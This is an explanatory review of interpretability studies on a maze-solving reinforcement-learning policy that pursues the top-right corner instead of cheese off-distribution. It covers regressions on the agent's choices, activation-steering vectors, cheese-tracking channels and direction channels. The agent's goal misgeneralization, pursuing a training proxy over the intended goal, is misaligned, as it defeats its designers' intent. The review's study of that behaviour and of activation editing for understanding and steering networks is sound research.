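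The researchers must therefore have rescaled the features. They probably standardized them by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. A rough calculation supports this. If the features were standardized and the scores followed a bell curve, the three-feature regression would predict that the mouse gets the cheese in about 71% of mazes, which is very close to the actual rate.

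On that assumption, the predicted probability in a maze with average distances is 1/(1 + e^(−1.355)), or 79%. With the other features unchanged, moving the cheese one standard deviation further from the corner lowers the probability to 49%, and moving it one standard deviation closer raises the probability to 94%. If both distances from the decision square to the cheese increase by one standard deviation, the probability falls to 57%. Neither account gives the standard deviations, so we don't know how many squares these changes represent.

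Dropping features one at a time also shows how much each contributes. Accuracy falls from 82.4% to 75.9% without the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, but only to 81.9% without the path distance from the decision square to the cheese, and to 81.7% without the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The last two losses are small because each of these distances can largely replace the other. Without both, only the distance from the cheese to the corner remains, and accuracy falls to 77.3%. Including the distance between the decision square and the cheese therefore raises accuracy by about five percentage points, but measuring it in a straight line as well as along the corridors adds only 0.7 points, or about 37 correct predictions in a set of 5,239 mazes.

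### Features that rise and fall together

Cheese that is many steps from the decision square is usually also far from it in a straight line. In these mazes the two distances have a correlation of 0.886, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. When features are this closely related, it is hard to separate their effects with a regression. Small changes in the data may shift weight from one to the other, and a coefficient may even have the wrong sign. Dan Braun, a reader of the team's first results, raised this problem, and Grietzer designed his follow-up analysis partly to deal with it.

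The standard diagnostic for overlap between features is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features account for. A factor of 1 means no overlap, and Grietzer treats anything above 4 as a warning. Of the three features he kept, the two distances between the decision square and the cheese each have a factor of about 4.6. The strongest predictor, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, has a factor of only 1.05, so it is almost independent of the other two.

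The overlap is much worse with all six features. The straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner square and to the 5×5 region are nearly the same measurement, and each has a variance inflation factor of about 108. This makes their coefficients roughly ten times as uncertain as they would be without the overlap (√108 ≈ 10.4), so the values −2.522 and 0.282 in the table should not be read as separate effects.

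The team consulted a statistician, who knew of no rigorous method that would be easy to apply but suggested adding and removing features to see whether the signs of the coefficients changed. Grietzer started with the six features that were predictive on their own and kept those whose coefficients stayed negative when the regression included all six. He repeated the test on thousands of random splits, on 200 random subsets of the features and on a new batch of 10,000 rollouts. The three features in the last column of the table passed, and he reports that their signs were very stable. He advises against relying on the sizes of the coefficients.

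This procedure is reasonable for checking whether an apparent effect is reliable. It is less suited to finding all the features that matter, because it discards any feature whose effect appears only when the regression also accounts for others. For this reason, it discarded several features describing the distance to the corner, which are important for judging the fixed-values hypothesis.

### Where the paper and the forum post disagree

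Grietzer published his analysis as a forum post before the paper he co-authored with Mini and colleagues came out. The post and the paper describe the same 5,239 mazes and report mostly identical numbers, but they differ on the evidence for one feature, the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese. This feature matters because a mouse that considered only discounted rewards would have no reason to use it.

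In the regression with all six features, the post gives this distance a coefficient of −0.523 and the paper gives it +0.523. The paper is probably missing a minus sign. Every other number in that regression is the same in both, and Mini and colleagues state that this feature is among the three that never changed sign, which would be false if the positive value were correct. In Grietzer's regression with four features, the coefficient is −0.515 and the others are close to their six-feature values.

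The accounts also differ on the random subsets. Mini and colleagues write that none of the three chosen features ever changed sign. Grietzer writes that the two distances between the decision square and the cheese never did, but that the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner changed sign a few times. That feature is the strongest predictor, but a few reversals are to be expected and do not cast much doubt on its effect. Some of the subsets must have included its near-duplicate, the straight-line distance to the 5×5 region, and two features that overlap so heavily can easily take opposite signs.

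In the second batch of 10,000 rollouts, Grietzer found that dropping the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese from the three-feature regression did not reduce accuracy. This surprised him, since his other results held up, and he calls it his biggest source of doubt about the feature. This is the most important difference between his account and that of Mini and colleagues, who say only that their conclusions held on another dataset.

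Grietzer therefore describes the evidence for this influence as weak but suggestive, and Turner said that in hindsight he would not have made it a headline result of the team's first write-up. The paper still presents it in the main text, where Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it, though they are more cautious in the appendix. The post's assessment is better supported, given a gain of 0.7 percentage points in one batch and none in the other. Grietzer suspects that the effect would have been clearer if the team had measured the mouse's move probabilities around the decision square instead of whether it got the cheese, but that would have taken considerably more work.

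The case against simple fixed values holds without this feature, because the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner is not part of the fixed-values rule either. Removing that distance reduces accuracy more than removing any other feature.

### Editing mazes by hand

Using 10,000 mazes with decision squares, monte m, a forum user working with the team, plotted how often the mouse got the cheese against the cheese's position relative to the corner. The mouse always succeeded when the cheese was in the top-right 5×5 and did clearly worse when it was farther away, though the decline was not linear. monte m cautioned that this correlation was not direct evidence that distance caused the change in behavior.

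Maze size, which was not among the eleven features, is a possible confounder. Cheese can be very far from the corner only in a large maze. Large mazes also have more forks and longer corridors, so the mouse may get the cheese less often in them even if the cheese attracts it just as strongly.

Path distance has a similar problem. Each extra step is another chance for a random move to take the mouse off course, so distant cheese would be harder to reach even if distance didn't weaken the mouse's motivation to reach it.

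Changing one thing in a maze and leaving the rest alone avoids most of these problems. In one maze, Mini and colleagues lengthened the corridor from the decision square to the cheese while holding the straight-line distances constant. The mouse became far less likely to turn towards the cheese. They measured the probability of the first move after the decision square, so the result can't be due to the mouse getting lost later. This is good evidence that path distance causally affects the choice.

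Grietzer reports that changing the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner also changed the mouse's behavior as expected. He had few results, and mixed ones, for the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese, which is hard to change without also changing the path. He describes this experience as extensive but not rigorous, and neither account includes the number of edits the team made or how many had the expected effect. The edits support the regressions, but they were not a controlled experiment.

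### The distance to the corner

In the team's first regression, the mouse was more likely to get the cheese when the decision square was further from the top-right 5×5 (coefficient +1.326). The researchers had expected the opposite, because training rewarded turns towards the cheese mostly near the top-right. They couldn't explain the result and suspected a statistical artifact. Grietzer later dropped the feature.

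In the follow-up, he found another positive coefficient when he added the path distance from the cheese to the corner to his three features. The new feature's coefficient was +1.099, though it had been negative when he used the feature alone, and accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.1%. When he also added the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5×5 region, that feature had a coefficient of +1.239, and the coefficient on the path distance from the cheese to the corner dropped to 0.038. Accuracy rose only to 84.5%. He advised against interpreting either feature, since their signs had changed, their contributions did not add up and they matched no intuitive mechanism.

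A simple mechanism would account for much of this, although neither Grietzer nor Mini and colleagues propose it. A reader of the first results informally suggested something similar: if a longer walk to the cheese makes the mouse less likely to go there, a longer walk to the corner should make it less likely to go to the corner.

The geometry of the mazes makes the idea more precise. Because they have no loops, the route from the cheese to the corner must pass through the decision square. Let c and t again be the path distances to the cheese and the corner, measured from the decision square, and let L be the path distance from the cheese to the corner. Then

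L = c + t.

In the small maze described at the start, for example, the cheese is eight steps from the fork and the corner is ten, so the cheese and the corner are eighteen steps apart. If a regression already includes c, adding L gives it exactly the same information as adding t. Writing b_L and b_c for the coefficients per step, the contribution of the two features to the score is

b_L × L + b_c × c = b_L × t + (b_L + b_c) × c.

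The positive coefficient on L is therefore a positive coefficient on t. With c held constant, the mouse is more likely to take the cheese when the corner is further away, as discounting predicts.

This also explains why the contributions did not add up. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5×5 region roughly measures t, so L adds little once the regression includes that distance. The same explanation suggests why t is useless by itself. When the decision square is near the corner, the cheese is often near the corner too, which makes the mouse more likely to take it, but the short walk to the corner makes the mouse less likely to do so. These two effects may roughly cancel until a regression accounts for both.

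If the agent has fixed values and a constant discount, only the difference t − c should matter. The coefficients on t and c should be equal in size and opposite in sign, which requires b_c = −2 × b_L. Grietzer's four-feature regression has coefficients of +1.099 for L and −1.211 for c, apparently in standardized units. Converted to steps, these satisfy the equation if the standard deviation of L is about 1.8 times that of c. That ratio is plausible for mazes of such different sizes, but it can't be checked without the standard deviations.

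Several things limit this inference. The coefficients come from regressions with heavily overlapping features, and Grietzer warns that their sizes are unreliable. A positive coefficient on t is also compatible with contextual influences, since the pull of the corner may weaken with distance. Chance moves could also partly explain it, because a mouse with a long walk to the corner has more opportunities to turn back and find the cheese.

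More importantly, discounting doesn't fully explain the agent's behavior. In the regression that includes L and c, which account for both path distances, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner has a coefficient of −2.181, larger in magnitude than the −1.405 in the three-feature regression. An agent with simple fixed values would ignore this distance, so the result strengthens the case against that hypothesis, though it also suggests that the agent does something like discounting.

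The case is not quite conclusive, because logistic regression assumes that each additional step changes the score by the same amount, and discounting may not work that way. If the mouse's move probabilities depend on the difference between two discounted values, an additional step matters more when the rewards are close than when they are far away, and straight-line distance may partly compensate for the regression's error. A more direct test, which neither account reports, would fit the fixed-values rule itself to the rollouts and then check whether straight-line distances improve its predictions.

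### A single objective that might fit

Grietzer and Turner proposed a utility function in which the mouse discounts the future, values being near the corner, and gets a constant bonus for being on the cheese. Ruling out simple fixed values would not rule out this function.

Their assumption that the mouse does not know that the cheese ends the episode does more work than it may seem to. Such a mouse expects to be able to sit on the cheese and collect the bonus turn after turn, so it is really choosing between two places to stay. To see what follows, let nearness be 1/(1 + distance), so that staying in the corner is worth 1 per turn. With a bonus B, staying on cheese at a straight-line distance r from the corner is worth B + 1/(1 + r) per turn. Ignoring the small amounts collected on the way, the mouse should go to the cheese if

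g^c × (B + 1/(1 + r)) > g^t,

where g is again the discount factor per step. Path distances matter through c and t, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner matters through r. These are the distances for which the regressions provide the best evidence.

The model can reproduce the contrasting detours with the same objective in both mazes. If B is 0.8 and g is 0.999, cheese three squares from the corner is worth 1.05 per turn, so the mouse prefers it to the corner and will make a four-step detour for it. Cheese thirty squares from the corner is worth only 0.83. If that cheese is two steps away and the corner is fifty, discounting reduces the corner's value to about 0.95, which is still higher, so the mouse walks past the cheese.

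But a mouse this patient should hardly care about the length of the path to the cheese. Another twenty steps reduce the value of the cheese by only 2%, yet lengthening the corridor made the real mouse far less likely to turn towards the cheese. With a discount factor of 0.9, path distance matters a great deal, but then the corner fifty steps away is worth almost nothing and the mouse should take the nearby cheese. A discount factor in between might fit both observations, as might a rule that makes the mouse's move probabilities very sensitive to small differences in value.

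Grietzer and Turner did not fit the utility model to their rollouts to see whether any such combination works, and Mini and colleagues don't test it either. The model would need three parameters: the bonus, the discount factor and the sensitivity of the mouse's choices. The three-feature regression uses four, counting the intercept, and reaches 82.4% on mazes it was not fitted to. If the utility model came close to that figure on the same mazes, the behavioral statistics would give little reason to prefer several contextual influences to a single objective.

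## What editing the network's activations shows about separate motivations

Researchers can look for separate motivations by changing one and checking whether the other persists. They run the network on an image, stop halfway, alter some of the activations, and let the remaining layers compute the move probabilities from the altered values. The trained parameters don't change, so the edit lasts only while the researchers keep applying it.

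If separate parts of the network attract the mouse to the cheese and to the top-right corner, one edit could weaken its attraction to the cheese while it still navigates competently to the corner, and another could strengthen its attraction to the corner. If the network mixes the two attractions inseparably, an edit aimed at one should also disturb the other or make the mouse navigate poorly.

A mouse with a single objective could pass this test too. The fixed-values mouse, whose one objective covers both destinations, has to locate the cheese from the image, so an edit that hid the cheese would leave it pursuing the corner. Interpreting each edit therefore requires knowing whether it changed the network's information about where something is or how strongly the mouse is attracted to it.

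### The cheese vector

Mini and colleagues run the network twice on the same maze with the mouse on its starting square, once with cheese and once without. Each time, they record the 32,768 activations of the layer about halfway through the network. They subtract the activations without cheese from those with cheese to get the cheese vector. They then subtract this vector from the layer's activations wherever the mouse goes in that maze.

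Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are (1, 3) when the image includes the cheese and (0, 2) when it doesn't. The cheese vector is the difference, (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). On the starting square, subtracting it gives (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2), so the mouse must act as if the cheese were gone. Once the mouse moves, the image changes and this is no longer guaranteed. On another square, the activations might be (4, 2) with cheese and (3.1, 0.8) without. Subtracting the same vector gives (3, 1), which is close to the no-cheese activations but not equal to them.

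The researchers measured the effect at the decision squares of 100 mazes. The median probability of the move towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of the move towards the top-right rose substantially, and the probability of other moves hardly changed. The cheese move became noticeably more likely in only one maze, by just 0.005. The mouse had lost most of its interest in cheese but kept its ability to get to the other destination.

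To check that they weren't just scrambling the network, the researchers also added random numbers of about the same size as the cheese vector's entries. The mouse's moves became somewhat incoherent, so the effect of the cheese vector depends on its particular values. This is a fairly weak control, however, because cheese affects only the activations around its own position, whereas random numbers across the whole layer would also corrupt the network's information about walls everywhere else. Random numbers confined to the area around the cheese would have been a closer comparison.

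### Hiding the cheese

Adding the vector hardly changed the probability of moving towards the cheese, and a vector from one maze had no effect in another where the cheese was elsewhere. The team had first guessed that the vector represented a general motivation to get cheese, but in that case adding it should have made the mouse more likely to pursue the cheese, and a vector from one maze should have worked in any other.

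Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector instead stops the network from detecting cheese at one place in the image. Adding it would strengthen the signal for cheese the network has already detected, which might make no difference. If so, the vector should transfer between mazes with cheese in the same place, even if their walls differ. It did transfer between two such mazes with quite different layouts.

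The vector also often worked when the cheese in the second maze was up to two squares away, in each direction, from its position in the first. This may be because the layer has only 16 activations spanning 25 squares, so moving the cheese two squares shifts the pattern by little more than one activation.

If subtracting the vector amounts to hiding the cheese, the mouse should behave just as it does in the same maze without cheese. Mini and colleagues show two mazes where it does and one where it doesn't. They conclude that hiding the cheese is an important but incomplete approximation of what the edit does.

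Each activation in the halfway layer depends on only a portion of the image, which explains part of this pattern. Mini and colleagues note that cheese in the middle of the image can affect a 10×10 block of the 16×16 activations in each channel, while cheese in the top-left corner can affect only a 5×5 block. The mouse should affect a block of about the same size as the cheese does.

Ten activations span roughly sixteen squares, so no activation depends on both the mouse and the cheese if they are further apart than that horizontally or vertically. If the cheese is that far from both the mouse's starting square and its present square, subtracting the vector removes the cheese's contribution exactly, and the match with a cheese-free maze follows arithmetically. Subtracting the vector can differ from hiding the cheese only if at least one of those squares is closer. The maze where the match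 failed was 5×5, so the mouse was never far from the cheese.

Turner tried the vector on the other networks in the series, which had trained with cheese in regions of different sizes. Subtracting it worked in every network that ever went out of its way for cheese, though the 2×2 network did so too rarely to give a clear result and the 14×14 network responded less cleanly. In the 6×6 network, adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in the maze he tried. Its failure to do so in the 5×5 network may therefore be peculiar to that network, and it doesn't support strong conclusions.

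### The top-right vector

The cheese vector shows that an edit can remove the attraction to cheese and leave the attraction to the corner. To do the reverse, Turner needed an edit aimed at the corner. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse heads for the top-right more strongly when the open squares extend closer to the extreme corner of the grid, so Turner made a copy of a maze with a corridor opened to that corner. He ran the network on both versions, with the mouse on its starting square and the cheese in the same place, and subtracted the original's activations from the copy's. The formula in the paper's main text reverses the subtraction, but the appendix agrees with Turner's account.

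Adding this vector attracted the mouse to the corner. In the maze where it normally stops on the right-hand side, well below the top-right corner, it went all the way up. Across their 100 decision squares, Mini and colleagues also found that adding the vector made the mouse more likely to move towards the corner.

In one maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding the whole vector had a strong one, but adding five times the vector did little more than adding it once. At ten times, the mouse still behaved fairly sensibly, but at twenty its moves stopped making sense. The vector usually had less effect in small mazes, and in one 3×3 maze it had none.

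Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the top-right. Mini and colleagues' explanation is that the network tracks a priority for reaching the corner and that adding the vector raises it. Subtracting the vector should then lower that priority, so the result does not fit easily with their explanation. Turner had no explanation for the asymmetry.

The way the vector was built may explain why adding it affects the agent more than subtracting it does. The two mazes used to build it differ only in whether certain squares are open, so the vector may signal an open corridor in that part of the image. Adding it where the maze has solid wall would give the later layers new information. Subtracting it there would have little effect because the network had not registered an opening to remove. Adding the cheese vector would fail because the network has already registered the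 cheese.

Some of the transfers between mazes fit this reading. A top-right vector from one maze sent the mouse to the top-right of another, and in a third maze it made the mouse tend to go up and then right. But a vector from a 3×3 maze drew the mouse towards the middle of a much larger one. The game draws small mazes in the middle of the image, so the top-right of a 3×3 maze lies near the centre of a large maze. A signal tied to a place in the image would have this effect, unlike a general preference for the top-right.

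When Turner subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. He had not expected the effects to combine so neatly. If the cheese is far from the corner, the vectors change different parts of the grid and barely interfere at this layer, but later layers could still have mixed their effects. They mostly did not, which is evidence that the two attractions contribute roughly additively to the mouse's choice. A single utility function with a term for each destination would be additive in this way, and so would the weighted sum of contextual influences. Turner and others later used activation differences in the same way to steer language models, starting with GPT-2 in 2023.

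### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The cheese vector covers the whole layer, so it can't show which activations matter. Grietzer looked through the channels that the vector changes most visibly and found that channel 55 has activations of around 0.6 at the cheese and −0.2 in the rest of the grid. When he set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse became slightly but reliably less attracted to the cheese, and he saw no other effect.

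He and Turner then inspected all 128 channels by eye and picked out eleven whose positive activations move when the cheese moves. This shows that the channels contain information about the cheese, but the later layers might use them for something else or barely use them.

Mini and colleagues tested this by resampling. While the network processed one maze, they replaced the activations in the eleven channels with those it computes for a different maze, and left the other 117 channels unchanged. If the later layers use the eleven channels only to locate the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the locations differ, the mouse should behave as if the cheese were at its location in the second maze.

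Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the second maze had cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The hypothesis can hold even though 40% is far below 100%, because cheese in a new position may lie down the same corridor as before, and in some mazes the mouse goes to the top-right wherever the cheese is. The 11% is harder to reconcile with the strict version of the hypothesis, under which it should be zero. The channels evidently carry some other information that weakly influences the mouse.

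A second measure gave weaker results. Mini and colleagues computed the move probabilities on every open square of 30 mazes and averaged how much resampling changed them. They also ran the test on eleven channels chosen at random from the others, and on two single channels.

| Channels resampled | Average change, cheese in the same place | Average change, cheese in a different place |
|---|---|---|
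| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55 | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52, chosen at random | 0.06% | 0.06% |

The cheese's location makes a difference for the eleven cheese-tracking channels but almost none for the control channels, as expected. However, the eleven channels change behavior by 0.88% even when the cheese has not moved, more than the control channels change it in either condition. Turner thought these results were somewhat weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true.

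The team suspects that it picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse's moves, so any disturbance in them shows up more. The comparison of channels 55 and 52 supports this, but one randomly chosen channel is weak evidence. Averaging over all squares also hides large changes in a few important places. In a maze with 100 open squares, a change of 60 percentage points at two forks and none elsewhere would average only 1.2 points. The decision-square test is therefore more meaningful, since the mouse chooses between cheese and corner at those squares. Together, the results suggest that the later layers use these channels mainly, but not only, as a guide to where the cheese is.

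### Steering with one activation

If the later layers get the cheese's position from channel 55, writing a false position into the channel should send the mouse to the wrong place. Mini and colleagues set one activation in the channel to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. Real cheese produces a value about one-ninth as large. The mouse often walked to the part of the maze corresponding to the edited activation, and in some mazes it went there instead of to the real cheese. In others it ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

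To measure how well this retargeting works, they took the cheese out of the maze, chose each open square in turn as a target, and computed how probable the direct route from the start to that square had become. The raw probability of a route shrinks with every step, so they used the geometric mean of the step probabilities:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n correct moves. If every correct move has a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9 whether the route has five steps or fifty.

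The score is lenient towards a single wrong turn. If a ten-step route has nine moves with probability 0.95 and one, at the fork, with probability 0.05, the score is about 0.71. The mouse would take the correct corridor only once in twenty attempts, so a score of 0.7 is compatible with retargeting that nearly always fails.

In 13×13 mazes, the edit to channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all target squares. Setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels raised the average to 0.695. This advantage persisted even when the researchers tried larger values in channel 55, so channel 55 is not the only channel that carries the information guiding the mouse towards cheese.

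Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has further cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the eleven channels. That is likely, but some of the shortfall may instead come from how crudely the edits imitate cheese. Real cheese produces a patch of normal-sized activations, together with whatever usually accompanies it in the other channels. The edit sets only one number per channel, and in channel 55 that number is far above its normal range.

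On average, retargeting worked less well as mazes grew, perhaps because a large maze has more squares far from the mouse's habitual route. Before measuring this, the team had thought, from looking at individual mazes, that the mouse was easier to redirect in larger ones.

### Belief or motivation

Mini and colleagues first described channel 55 in a forum post, and a reader asked why they treated it as part of a motivation to seek cheese. The channel might just encode the network's belief about where the cheese is. Its activations change when the cheese moves, as such a belief should.

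The objection matters because a single objective would be just as easy to retarget. A mouse that wanted only cheese might keep a map with one entry for the cheese's position. Writing a false position into that map could send the mouse to any square without changing what it wanted. The fixed-values mouse would respond to the edits in the same way. It would follow a false cheese signal if the signalled place was near enough, and it would go to the corner if the cheese was deleted from its map. Subtracting the cheese vector produced that second result.

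Grietzer answered that he thinks of each channel as a perceptual gate to its own cheese-pursuing computation, rather than as one of several interchangeable copies of the same belief. Channels 42 and 88, for example, both mark the cheese's location, but they seem to start computations that encourage the mouse to pursue it under slightly different conditions.

This is the more substantial of the team's two replies, because further experiments could confirm or refute its claim about the network. Some evidence supports it. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, whereas editing channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. A separate analysis, which traced how much each activation contributed to the output, also indicated that the later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently. If several pathways to cheese operate in different situations, the contextual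 description fits the network's internal workings as well as the mouse's behavior. But Mini and colleagues concede that they can't steer the mouse reliably with channel 42 and don't yet understand in depth how the later layers use these channels.

The other reply concerned the meaning of "motivation." The team uses "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean a part of the network's computation that draws the mouse towards a location, which is the cheese's location if there is any cheese. Every motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that are not themselves motivations, and marking a location can be one of them. Turner similarly defines the network as "wanting" something if it steers the mouse towards that thing in certain contexts, though he allows that he might change his mind about whether this describes the top-right vector.

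The definition is reasonable, but under it both channel 55 and the single-minded mouse's map entry count as part of a motivation, so it doesn't help us decide how many objectives the agent has.

The reader also doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, changing its beliefs may alter its behavior in ways that are hard to predict, whereas changing its values might not. The team agreed, and said its main purpose was to learn how training builds motivations, not to gain this kind of control.

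An edit that clearly changed a motivation would make cheese more or less attractive wherever it was, without making the network act as if the cheese had moved or disappeared. The team first thought the cheese vector did this, but the failed additions and transfers showed otherwise. The top-right vector doesn't clearly do it either, if it works by signalling an open corridor. The lack of such an edit is only weak evidence against separate motivations, because the relative strength of the two attractions may be set by the fixed parameters of later layers. If so, changing the activations halfway through the network couldn't isolate it.

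### Signals far from the route to the corner

In the recorded runs, the mouse was less likely to take cheese far from the top-right of the maze. Perhaps the network is worse at detecting cheese there. Editing the cheese-tracking channels can test this, because the edits supply the cheese signal without relying on detection.

For some of their examples, Mini and colleagues resampled the eleven channels from mazes with cheese in the top-right or bottom-right corner. In most cases with a bottom-right signal, the mouse still went towards the top-right. They also measured retargeting over the first 100 mazes, using the seven of the eleven channels that seemed most effective. The average score was about 0.9 for targets on the route from the start to the top-right corner, fell below 0.3 for targets 25 steps off that route, and levelled off at around 0.2 beyond that.

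The researchers set the activations to the same value for every target, so poor detection can't explain the decline. At least part of it must arise after the halfway layer, where the network responds less to the same signal when it marks a place far from the usual route. This agrees with the finding from the behavioral statistics that the cheese's position matters.

Editing the network's activations does not show that the weight on cheese varies with context. The number of steps from the route to the target is the path distance from the decision square to the target. A mouse with fixed values would also lose interest in cheese as that distance grows, because it discounts the reward. The edit isn't needed to explain the high scores on the route itself, since the mouse goes that way by default.

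Mini and colleagues divided each square's score by its score without the edit, to allow for the mouse's habits. The ratio peaked at about five for targets close to the route and declined further away, but stayed above one. The edit therefore made squares at every distance more reachable on average. Ordinary discounting could also produce the decline with distance.

One member of the team guessed that, in the largest mazes, editing about eleven activations would bring the mouse to the top-left about 50% of the time and to the bottom-right about 14% of the time. These corners are equally far from the top-right in a straight line, and equally far from the mouse's start. If the guess is even roughly right, straight-line distance from the top-right does not fully determine how well a cheese signal works. However, the team had not calculated these rates, and the paths to the two corners may differ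 in length.

A better experiment would write the same activation at pairs of targets that differ only in their straight-line distance from the corner, with all path distances equal. A consistent preference for the target nearer the corner would count against fixed values, as it would with real cheese.

### The four hypotheses after the edits

The editing results also contradict the one-proxy hypothesis, which the recorded behavior had already cast doubt on. The mouse changes course when researchers edit its activations to hide the cheese or signal it somewhere else, so it must place some value on cheese. But cheese can't be its only objective, because it still travels purposefully to the top-right when an edit stops the network from detecting any.

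The editing results are all consistent with the fixed-values hypothesis, which allows separate information about each destination, additive effects when researchers change both, and a weaker response to distant targets. The evidence against it is still the statistical finding that straight-line distance helps predict the mouse's choice. The results are also consistent with the elaborate utility function, in which the later layers would assign a lower value to cheese that the channels mark as far from the corner.

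The edits give the contextual-influences hypothesis some support but don't settle it. Mini and colleagues associate several claims with shard theory, including that goals consist of smaller circuits that people can activate or manipulate separately, and they believe they found such circuits. They were able to change how the mouse pursued cheese by editing several parts of the network one at a time. But a network can store one fact in eleven channels and still use it for one purpose, so the number of channels doesn't show how many motivations the network has.

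The different effects of channels 42 and 55 are more relevant, because they suggest that cheese attracts the mouse through different computations in different parts of the maze. Confirming this would require tracing the cheese signal through the later layers, where the network turns a location into a move. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the end of this process, including a channel in the last convolutional layer whose activity is related to whether the cheese lies upwards.

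## Direction signals in the last convolutional layer

The channels that track the cheese are about halfway through the network, so the later layers may weigh the cheese against the corner. Jan Betley examined the last convolutional layer in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a forum post from July 2023 that began as a final project for ARENA, a training programme in AI safety engineering. Betley studied the same network as Mini and colleagues and used their software, but did not build directly on their results.

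Only two layers follow the last convolutional layer. Both are fully connected, so every output depends on every input, and together they turn that layer's activations into move probabilities.

### Two mazes that differ by one wall

Betley made two mazes that differed only in the position of one wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse had to go up in one maze and right in the other. Only parts of the network whose activations differ between the mazes can distinguish the two moves, and those that differ a lot might do so. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 showed the strongest effect.

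Betley then rotated the mazes to get eight images and added up the channel's activations in each. This layer has no negative activations, so nothing cancels in the sum. The sum was 36.7 and 35.3 in the two images where the route to the cheese began with a move up, and between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six. High activations appeared only around the mouse, so the channel seems to signal the next step, "go up", rather than the cheese's location.

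The cheese stayed in the same place while the wall moved, so a channel that marked the cheese's location would have had similar activations in both mazes, and the comparison would have missed it. The method can find direction signals but can't rule out other signals in the layer.

Ten channels stood out in the comparison. Judging from the same few images, channel 71 also signals up, channels 17 and 123 signal down, channel 112 signals left and channel 73 signals right. Others combine directions, such as channel 21, which is high when the route goes down or left. Betley checked only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes, and reports that both interpretations were correct and that the two channels were not cherry-picked.

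### What a high value predicts

In random 25×25 mazes, a sum above 30 in channel 121 meant that the route to the cheese almost certainly led up, but only when the cheese was in the top-right 5×5 region.

To see how this affects behaviour, Betley collected 2,000 mazes in which the sum exceeded 30 when the mouse was on the decision square, 1,000 with the cheese in the training region and 1,000 with it outside. In all of them, moving up led either to the cheese or to the corner. Betley recorded whether up was the mouse's most likely move, and did the same for channel 73 and moves to the right.

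| Channel with a sum above 30 | Cheese's position | Move leads to cheese, mouse makes it | Move leads to cheese, mouse doesn't | Move leads to corner, mouse makes it | Move leads to corner, mouse doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 (up) | Top-right 5×5 | 99.5% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 121 (up) | Elsewhere | 34.7% | 4.4% | 60.4% | 0.5% |
| 73 (right) | Top-right 5×5 | 98% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 73 (right) | Elsewhere | 33% | 0% | 65% | 2% |

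When channel 121 is high, the mouse goes up in 99.7% of mazes with cheese in the training region and 95.1% of mazes with cheese elsewhere. It responds to the signal in nearly the same way in both groups, but in the second group going up usually leads to the corner. The results for channel 73 were so similar that Betley triple-checked the code for a mistake.

The training-region results also show that these channels do not simply signal the way to the corner. A channel that followed the corner would have been high when up led there, but up led to the cheese in 99.5% of the mazes. The channel therefore distinguishes the two destinations almost perfectly within the training region.

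Betley suggests that goal misgeneralization may be traceable to specific channels that are not robust off distribution. The table gives some reason to think that many channels go wrong together. With the cheese in the training region, channel 121 was high in five mazes where up led to the corner, and the mouse did not go up in three of them. Channel 73 made the same kind of error in 2% of mazes, and the mouse never followed it. Other parts of the network apparently outweighed the mistaken signals. Off distribution, the mouse followed channel 121 towards the corner in 604 of 609 mazes, so the rest of the network seldom outweighed it. The comparison rests on only five training-region mazes for channel 121.

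The difference between the rows is hard to interpret. Betley notes that decision squares in the training-region mazes are on average closer to both the cheese and the corner, and that readers should discount the extreme contrast because the comparison did not control for this. The off-distribution percentages also depend on how often up leads to the corner. The corner is the highest and rightmost point of the maze, so up probably leads there more often than it leads to cheese in a random position. A fairer measure would compare how often channel 121 is high when up leads to the cheese with how often it is high when up leads to the corner.

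### Setting channel 121 to zero

These figures are correlations. To test whether channel 121 causes the mouse to go up, Betley placed the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes and ran the network normally and with the channel set to zero. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and seldom needs to go up to reach the cheese, so removing a "go up" signal should help it. The mazes were 15×15 because the mouse almost never reaches cheese in the bottom-right corner of a 25×25 maze.

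| | Normal network reached the cheese | Normal network did not |
|---|---|---|
| Edited network reached the cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| Edited network did not | 3.5% | 42.2% |

The success rate rose from 40.1% to 52.3%. The four published figures add up to 98%, and the post does not explain the missing 2%. Even if only the normal network succeeded in every missing maze, the edited network would still be about ten percentage points ahead. Chance is an implausible explanation, because the edit turned failure into success in about 157 mazes and success into failure in about 35.

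Betley concludes that high values in channel 121 make the mouse go up. That is the most likely explanation, but the experiment counted arrivals at the cheese rather than moves up, and Betley did not zero an unrelated channel as a control. An edit that only made the mouse less decisive might also help it in mazes where its usual choice is wrong. Mazes with cheese in the top-left would be a useful check, because the same edit should make the mouse less successful there.

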